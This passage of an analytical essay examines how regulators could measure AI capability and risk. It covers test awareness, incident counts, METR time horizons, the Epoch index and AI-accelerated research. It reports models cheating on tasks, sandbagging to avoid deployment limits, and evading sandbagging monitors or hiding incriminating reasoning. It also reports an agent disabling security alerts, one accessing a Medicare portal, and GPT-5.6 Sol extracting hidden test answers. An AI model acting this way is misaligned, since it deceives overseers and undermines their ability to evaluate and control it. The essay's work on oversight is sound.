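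Knowing the rate isn't enough to correct a score, because awareness can make a model look better or worse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was given a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an added line told it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

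OpenAI's November study found the opposite effect. All six models it tested respected warnings and access restrictions less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their success seemed to depend heavily on what they thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3 percent of runs where they correctly guessed its purpose, but in only 22.8 percent of runs where they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated a genuine warning as a trick. The researchers matched test cases with real ones only approximately, so the size of the gap between the test and real use is uncertain.

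Testers can try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by weakening the internal patterns associated with that awareness, and misbehaviour rose modestly in some tests, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic is cautious about this result, which is sensible because a model may use its suspicion that a situation is artificial to recognise misuse. In that case, removing the suspicion changes more than the model's belief that it is being tested.

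The main worry with capability tests is *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, which always lowers the score. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on evaluations and found that it could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch sandbagging. The test didn't measure how often Astra would do this unprompted. But according to an 80,000 Hours podcast transcript (2026), researchers have caught other models deliberately doing badly after the models worked out that a high score would prevent their deployment. Under a capability limit, a high score would likewise prevent the deployment of any model near the threshold.

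Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given its high awareness and the three days available for testing. A regulator with the same report would have an exact count of misbehaviour but little idea how to apply it to the real world.

### Incidents, detection and reporting

Counting incidents in real use avoids artificial tests. But the number that reaches a regulator depends on more than how many incidents occur. If $I$ is the number of incidents, $d$ the share that somebody detects and $r$ the share of those that the developer reports, the count is

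$$N = I \cdot d \cdot r$$

Suppose a developer has 200 incidents in one year and 160 the next. In between, it improves its monitoring.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents, $I$ | 200 | 160 |
| Share detected, $d$ | 20% | 50% |
| Share of those reported, $r$ | 50% | 50% |
| Count, $N$ | 20 | 40 |

The number of reported incidents doubles even though actual incidents fall by a fifth. A limit of 30 reported incidents would penalise the developer in its safer year, and the developer could have complied by not changing its monitoring.

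With Astra, OpenAI recently extended its internal monitoring to every use of the model with tools, added similar monitoring for customers, and increased the number of categories of misbehaviour it tracks from 6 to 11. All three changes would raise the incident count even if the model behaved as before.

A model can also affect how much its monitors detect. OpenAI simulated the same 54,218 coding tasks with both Sol and Astra, and its monitor flagged 73 serious cases for Sol and 34 for Astra, a fall of 53 percent. But the company judged misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and it found that Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information. If the monitor caught 80 percent of Sol's serious cases but only 60 percent of Astra's, the true fall would be 38 percent. The detection rate would have to fall by more than half to explain the whole difference, so some of the improvement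 is probably real. But if Astra did three times as much work as Sol, the number of flagged cases would rise from 73 to 102.

Infobae describes an OpenAI agent that disabled detection by turning off security alerts. It did so because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, the company's chat system, and it interpreted the instruction as covering monitoring notifications.

Incident counts also need revision when incidents are discovered or reported late. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident came to light in August, and a report followed in September. Anthropic's disclosure in July covered breaches that dated back to April. A count for April to June, published at the end of June, would have missed all of these. A rule with quarterly limits would have to specify whether an incident counts toward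 the quarter in which it happened, was discovered or was reported. If the reporting date were used, a developer near its limit could delay a report by a few weeks so that the incident counted toward the next quarter.

Regulators currently have little basis for estimating $d$. Issues in Science and Technology cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but providers can report only the incidents they notice.

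One way to estimate $d$ is to plant known incidents and see how many the monitors catch. OpenAI already uses artificial cases to check its monitor. Another way is to compare two independent searches. Suppose an automatic monitor finds 40 incidents, human auditors find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The monitor caught 12 of the auditors' 30, or 40 percent, which suggests a total of about 100 incidents. That total is a better guide to danger than either count, but it is an estimate, and it assumes the two searches miss different things. If both miss subtle incidents, the true total is higher.

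## Capability scores fitted from many tests

Analysts can fit a statistical model to many test results to produce a capability score, rather than rely on a single pass rate. The two best-known scores of this kind are METR's time horizon, expressed in hours, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, expressed in points. Analysts can use either one to track AI progress over several years on a single scale.

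### From task to time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them. METR pays skilled professionals to complete each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. For example, times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable human time, it generally uses an expert's estimate. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

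METR fits a logistic curve to these results. If $t$ is the length of a task, the model's chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

where $h$ and $\beta$ are the two numbers that METR estimates for each model. At $t = h$ the chance is exactly half, so $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for a chance of 80 percent gives

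$$t_{80} = h \cdot 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$$

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50 percent horizon is 10.7 times as long as the 80 percent horizon, or 3.42 doublings, so $\beta$ is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41. Each time the task length doubles, the odds of success fall by a third. The model's chance of success is 60 percent at about two and a half hours, 50 percent at almost five and 40 percent at almost ten.

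Such a flat curve makes the horizon sensitive to small changes in performance. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded 45 percent of the time instead of 50 percent at 289 minutes, with the same slope, its horizon would have been 205 minutes.

The choice of success rate matters even more. The same curve gives a 99 percent horizon of about seven seconds and a 10 percent horizon of over 200 hours. A regulator worried about attackers who can keep trying might want the 10 percent figure, but METR has no tasks nearly that long to check it against.

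The hours describe how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the AI model works on it. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model has an even chance of solving each two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

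### Where judgement enters

METR's choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). About 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the original set, although the leading models' time horizons were in that range for most of 2025. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said the team made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

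A few tasks can change a score a lot. METR keeps about 85 percent of its tasks private. When it left out the public ones, most models' 50 percent horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is probably just good at this kind of work, so its horizon depends on how much of that work METR includes.

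The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of its estimates for untimed tasks fall within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out for the longest tasks, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up among the longest. To measure the effect, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, saw how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. That reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36 percent, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent. Witkin also objects, in *Against the METR graph*, that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of its own peers.

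A model's 50 percent horizon can fall when the model improves, because of the shape of the fitted curve. A logistic curve implies near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail these. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A developer whose model was just above a limit on the 50 percent horizon could therefore get it under the limit by fixing occasional failures on easy tasks. A limit on the 80 percent horizon would not have this fault, at least in this case.

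METR also tried about ten other curves. Estimates for Opus 4.6 varied across them by a factor of about 1.5 at 50 percent and 2 at 80 percent. The curve that best predicted results on tasks it hadn't been fitted to used the same slope for every model, unlike METR's standard method.

METR chooses $h$ and $\beta$ to make the observed results as likely as possible. Until March 2026, it maximised an expression with an unintended extra effect:

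$$10\sum_t w_t\big[S_t\ln p_t+(1-S_t)\ln(1-p_t)\big]-\beta^2$$

Here $S_t$ is the share of successful attempts at task $t$, $p_t$ is the chance of success given by the curve, and $w_t$ is a weight that reduces the influence of large families of similar tasks. The last term is *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps a fitted model from taking extreme values. The penalty made every curve a little too flat, which raised the 50 percent horizons of the strongest models. METR has since made it too small to matter.

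The table shows how much some of these choices change the result for Opus 4.6.

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Perfect results on tasks under 15 minutes | About 9 h |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

A limit of eight hours would stop Opus 4.6 under the first two analyses and allow it under the other three. All five results lie inside METR's confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. He also quotes David Rein of METR, who insisted that the organisation means it when it calls the measurement extremely noisy.

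### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same runs.

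| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as successes | Over 270 h | Not reported |

Each treatment has some justification. A model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, which supports counting the attempt as a failure, but it might have been able to do the task honestly. Excluding such attempts avoids guessing, but it left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. A regulator worried about hacking might reasonably regard breaking into a test as a demonstration of skill.

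METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A 24-hour limit would have allowed Sol under METR's usual rule and stopped it under either alternative, so the developer and the regulator would have argued about how to classify cheating.

The problem seems to have grown quickly. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report credited to Smith, gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours if exploits count. Counting exploits thus raises its horizon by a factor of 2.3, compared with at least 24 for Sol.

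METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure works well when developers want high scores, because a model gains nothing by cheating. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have competed over their time horizons, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* If a safety rule limited time horizons, the same scoring would reward cheating, since a model that cheated on the long tasks would get a shorter horizon. Testers could fix the loopholes and rerun those tasks. They could also reword the instructions, which METR believes can affect how often a model cheats.

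Outsiders also need the developer's consent to see such results. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

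### What revisions would do to a limit in hours

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its original 170, removed 15 and revised 53. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists the old and new horizons. Each of the three newer models in the table below would have been within some round-number limit by its old horizon and over that limit by its new one.

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Change | Limit newly exceeded |
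|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% | None |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% | 5 hours |

METR's correction of the regularisation mistake on 3 March reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. A cut of just over 6 percent would have brought Opus 4.5 back under five hours. Anthropic could then have been within the limit in December, over it in January and within it again in March without changing the model. A cut of about 16 percent would have been needed to bring GPT-5 back under three hours.

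The January revision was still an improvement. The extra tasks lowered the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. A law that tied its limit to the original tasks to avoid surprises would have kept the wider interval, and one that also required the original calculation would have kept the regularisation mistake.

A limit on the rate of progress would have been no more stable. The revision lowered the older models' estimated horizons and raised the newer ones', which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Under a rule that allowed one doubling every 100 days, the industry would have been within the limit before the revision and over it afterwards. METR attributes the change partly to new tasks of slightly different difficulty.

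### Running out of long tasks

To put an upper bound on what a model can do, testers need tasks that it fails. METR's revised set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none above 30 hours. People have completed five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the revised set as nearly saturated.

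METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview. When it added the model to its public tracker on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR had added no newer model by August, and the tracker lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. METR publishes results when it has the capacity and an estimate it is confident in, which is reasonable for a research group. But a regulator with a limit in hours would need a figure for every model, and could not currently enforce a limit of 24 hours.

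Wide intervals also make it hard to compare models. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially even though Sonnet is obviously better. This overstates the problem a little. The intervals include uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks, but both models attempted many of the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. METR can therefore be more confident that one model beats another than that either has a horizon of a particular length. This favours rules that compare a model with its predecessor over rules that set an absolute number of hours.

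Even a precise horizon might not describe real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal company data to estimate that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's measure are 33 and 41 times as long. The gap exists partly because people who already know a project work faster than METR's contractors, perhaps up to 10 times as fast. That would still leave a three- or fourfold gap, which might be because real work is messier than a test. However, some dangerous activities may be closer to the test. For example, an attacker trying to break into a computer usually gets a clear signal of success.

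### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids human times altogether. Epoch AI's *Overview* says that it combines 41 benchmarks, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded. The method adapts *item response theory*, which test designers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

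$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, or its score on the index. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

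The curve resembles METR's, but nobody times the tasks. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark results. A model gets a high score by doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. This circularity lets Epoch compare models that never took the same tests, but it also makes old scores change.

Suppose a model scores 70 percent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, which implies a capability of 148.5. Epoch then adds several weaker models that do surprisingly well on the same benchmark, and the fit lowers its difficulty to 137. The first model's 70 percent now implies a capability of 145.5. If the benchmark is one of ten with equal influence, the model's index score falls by about 0.3.

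A model's score can also change when new test results shift the models that define the scale. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them. Suppose that before this scaling, Sonnet is at 0, GPT-5 is at 2 and a newer model is at 2.5. The newer model then scores 155. If new test results raise GPT-5 to 2.1, the newer model's score drops to 153.8, even though it hasn't been retested. Under a release limit of 154, the newer model would become releasable because of new results for a rival's older model.

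Published revisions can be small. Epoch gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that when the index began, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, o1's revision is equivalent to a 6 percent change in the horizon, much less than the changes METR made in January. But this is only one model, and changes in method could have larger effects. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* mentions that Epoch has replaced its original way of fitting the index with a Bayesian one. Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that Epoch now also uses each model's best result across settings instead of scoring the settings separately.

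### How well the case for fitted scores holds up

One argument for fitted scores is that they outlast any single test. This is largely true of the Epoch index, because analysts can add a harder benchmark and connect it to the old ones through models tested on both. But Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10 and 90 percent. A model that scored above 90 percent on all but three benchmarks would get no index score, although regulators would most need a score for a model that capable. METR's horizon shows that a fitted measure can have this problem. Both scores remain useful only while somebody keeps producing harder tests.

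A fitted score should also be harder to manipulate through one benchmark, though this depends on the benchmark. If two benchmarks are equally noisy, their influence on the score of a model near their difficulty is proportional to the square of their slopes, so ARC-AGI would count almost seven times as much as WeirdML. In an index made of one benchmark like ARC-AGI and nine like WeirdML, a developer that wanted a lower score could reduce the index by about 2 points by letting its model drop from 48 to 25 percent on the first benchmark. A comparable drop on one of the others, from 49 to 39 percent, would reduce the index by only about 0.3 points.

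If a model deliberately underperformed on every test, its index score would fall by the full amount, and averaging across tests would not reduce the error. Faulty or contaminated benchmarks can also push many scores in the same direction. Epoch runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which limits how much a developer can gain by publishing selectively. Using each model's best result also prevents a developer from lowering a model's score by adding results from a weak setting. These safeguards suit a capability limit well, provided Epoch or a regulator can test the model before release.

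Developers could also improve a model in ways that barely raise its index score. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model can be very capable in its field and still get a low general score. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but says that they can't be used to follow long-term trends within each field. They are therefore unsuitable for a limit on how fast hacking ability may grow. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability score with four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. A regulator that adopted this version would need four limits, or a rule for combining the scores.

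Publishing code and uncertainty estimates helps outsiders find problems. Epoch's code is public, and METR publishes its code and data. Independent analysts have used METR's data to fit other models, and a participant in the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* concluded that estimates of the 80 percent horizon already depend heavily on prior assumptions. But openness doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch an error quickly, since METR's regularisation mistake affected its results until March 2026.

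A published interval also leaves out uncertainty about the statistical model itself. It shows only how far a score could vary if that model is right. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the spacing between scores comes from modelling assumptions. A rule that allowed a gain of 5 points per release would treat a step from 150 to 155 as equal to one from 160 to 165, but the two steps might add very different amounts of danger.

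A developer can use the same method without making the underlying test results public. Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Outsiders can read about the method but can't recalculate the scores.

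## Estimates of how much AI speeds up its own development

Analysts also use Anthropic's private version of the Epoch index, the AECI, to estimate how much faster the company's models improve because AI helps to build them. In symbols, this AI-attributable acceleration is

$$A = \frac{v}{v_0}$$

where $v$ is the observed pace of progress and $v_0$ is the pace without help from AI. Analysts can estimate $v$ from test scores. For $v_0$, they start from the developer's pace in some earlier period and judge how much of the change since then would have happened anyway, through hiring, more chips or good ideas.

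A rule could skip that judgement and limit $v$, since fast progress is hard to keep up with whatever causes it. The reason to single out AI's contribution is that it may compound. Extra hiring speeds up research once, but the pace can keep rising if each model speeds up work on the next. METR began its investigation of Anthropic because such a process could suddenly produce extreme and risky capabilities.

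### The threshold in Anthropic's own policy

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that AI automating research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, is plausibly the cause.

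Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. She concludes from METR's public report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic was more cautious in its share sale filing that week, saying it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Both positions are defensible, because the conditions leave a lot to judgement, including the choice of baseline. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend in METR's chart of AECI scores at 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, as METR estimates, the earlier pace was about 15 points a year. But if Anthropic once kept up 18 points a year for several months, the ratio measured against that period is only 1.6, and somebody has to decide whether several months is long enough to count. Including expected progress would make the threshold easier to meet, since a forecast could trigger it before the pace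 has doubled.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

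METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The report did disclose that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment. According to Benzinga (2026), this was because the company's most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

### METR's investigation

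METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. The data Anthropic shared included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and compute, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys, according to METR's list, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

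The main public result is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered non-public evidence, and its overall judgement is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It makes sense that this range is wider than the confidence interval, which doesn't account for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing. METR's team had some disagreements, according to NewsBreak's copy of an Associated Press article, and Brinsa attributes the doubling estimate to most but not all of the staff involved.

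The estimate depends on which models are included. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in its system card for Haiku 5.5. METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when analysts include other companies' models. Under a limit of 1.8, Anthropic could have complied by leaving its newest models out of the calculation.

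The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. To see why this matters for a limit on pace, suppose an index that normally rises by 15 points a year rises by 29. The next year should bring another 29 points if the pace has changed, but only 15 if the extra 14 came from a single jump. A rule based on the previous 12 months would treat the two cases alike and might restrict a developer that had already returned to its normal pace. dprkay accepts that METR's evidence rules out a jump alone, but distinguishing a smaller jump from a steeper slope may require data from more models.

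METR lists reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in other work, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates have risen again recently, and AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it is less sure about the future. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more information.

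METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. According to Cotra, Anthropic's redactions include the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Readers can therefore debate the 1.9 figure but cannot check the attribution. thezvi infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. This may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them.

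In his reply, which ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish wrote that he shares many of METR's conclusions, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands against its policy. He also defended the redactions, so that analysis may not make METR's attribution easier to check.

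### Dividing the acceleration between AI and other causes

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. To convert this to a value for $A$, an analyst must decide what the 80 percent is a share of. Let $R$ be the current pace divided by the earlier pace, and let $q$ be the share due to AI.

An additive split gives AI a share of the extra pace, so the result is $1+q(R-1)$. This is how fast progress would be, relative to the earlier pace, if AI were the only thing that had changed. A multiplicative split assumes that AI and other causes each multiply the pace, and gives $R^q$. Another approach removes AI's share of the extra pace and divides the observed pace by what remains:

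$$A = \frac{R}{1+(1-q)(R-1)}$$

With $R = 1.9$ and $q = 0.8$, the pace without AI would have been 1.18 times the earlier pace, so $A$ is 1.9 / 1.18, or 1.61.

| Total acceleration, $R$ | Additive split | Multiplicative split | Observed pace ÷ pace without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (lower bound) | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.36 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.72 | 1.67 | 1.61 |
| 2.8 (upper bound) | 2.44 | 2.28 | 2.06 |

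If a rule limited AI-attributable acceleration to 2, Anthropic would be within the limit at the lower bound and the central estimate but over it at the upper bound, whichever method the regulator used, so the rule would have to specify which of these values counts. The method also matters when the result is near the limit. At a total of $R = 2.4$, the additive split gives 2.12 and the multiplicative split 2.01, both over the limit, but dividing by the pace without AI gives 1.88, which is within it.

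The 80 percent figure for AI's share of the acceleration is a rough guess. If AI accounted for half of a 1.9-fold acceleration, the additive split would give 1.45. If AI accounted for all of it, every method would give 1.9. At the central estimate, Anthropic is therefore below the limit of 2 whatever AI's share is.

Anthropic's threshold avoids most of this arithmetic because total progress has to double, but AI only has to be a plausible cause. This makes the threshold easier to apply, but it is unclear whether it would be met if AI caused half of the doubling and a burst of hiring caused the other half.

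Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's rounder total of 2 and calculate an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026. They all now think 2027 will probably bring AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team working without AI. METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change, which is a lot of weight to put on an estimate whose main evidence is redacted.

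### From faster staff to faster progress

Anthropic employees give much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express notes that this is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees is not the same as speeding up the company.

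A 12-fold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling for the company. Suppose a researcher spends 60 percent of the week on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other 40 percent on work that AI doesn't affect, such as waiting for experiments. The week's work then takes 0.6/12 + 0.4 = 0.45 of a week, so the researcher is about 2.2 times as fast overall.

Cotra works in the opposite direction and asks how much faster staff must be if total progress has doubled. Capabilities grow through both more training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half of the growth and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If compute supplied only a third, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so she assumes that labour and experiment compute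 matter equally:

$$\text{pace of better methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{experiment compute}}$$

If experiment compute stays the same, doubling the speed of research requires four times as much effective labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10, with wide uncertainty. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12 that employees reported.

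The match is weaker support than it looks, because a survey result of 4 or of 20 could also have matched a reasonable version of the model. If the pace depended on the cube root of labour instead of the square root, the same range of 2 to 3 would imply 8 to 27 times as much labour. If it depended on labour to the power of two-thirds, the range would imply about 3 to 5 times as much.

Employees' answers may also measure something other than the quantity used in the model. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from an earlier Mythos model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained what this would mean under one straightforward interpretation. Anthropic would be equally happy to keep the AI help it had or to give up all AI help and have employees who got four hours of work done in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research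 considered a gain that large very unlikely. Employees answering a quick poll may have been thinking mainly about code.

### What trials and surveys can establish

A randomised trial comes closest to measuring how long the same work would take without AI, because it has people do some tasks with AI and similar tasks without it. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster. Because the developers were wrong even about the direction of the effect, self-reports aren't a safe way to decide whether a company has crossed a limit. The trial doesn't show, however, that Anthropic's employees are equally wrong about the much better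 models of 2026.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) explains why the results are unreliable.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

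An 18 percent fall in task time means working about 1.2 times as fast. The true gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and had trouble saying how long each task took.

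These problems will get worse as AI improves, because the people who would lose the most by working without it are the ones whose results matter most. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments and higher pay for participants. A regulator could also require a developer to run brief trials with its own staff, who would have less freedom to drop out. But a week without AI would be a poor guide to how a year of research without it would have gone, because the staff would still benefit from methods and tools that AI had helped to build.

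Surveys are cheaper than trials and cover more people. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. Their answers were broadly consistent but could share a bias. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that participants in the earlier trial had badly misjudged their own speed. Knowing that a high average would lead a regulator to restrict their company's best models could also change people's answers.

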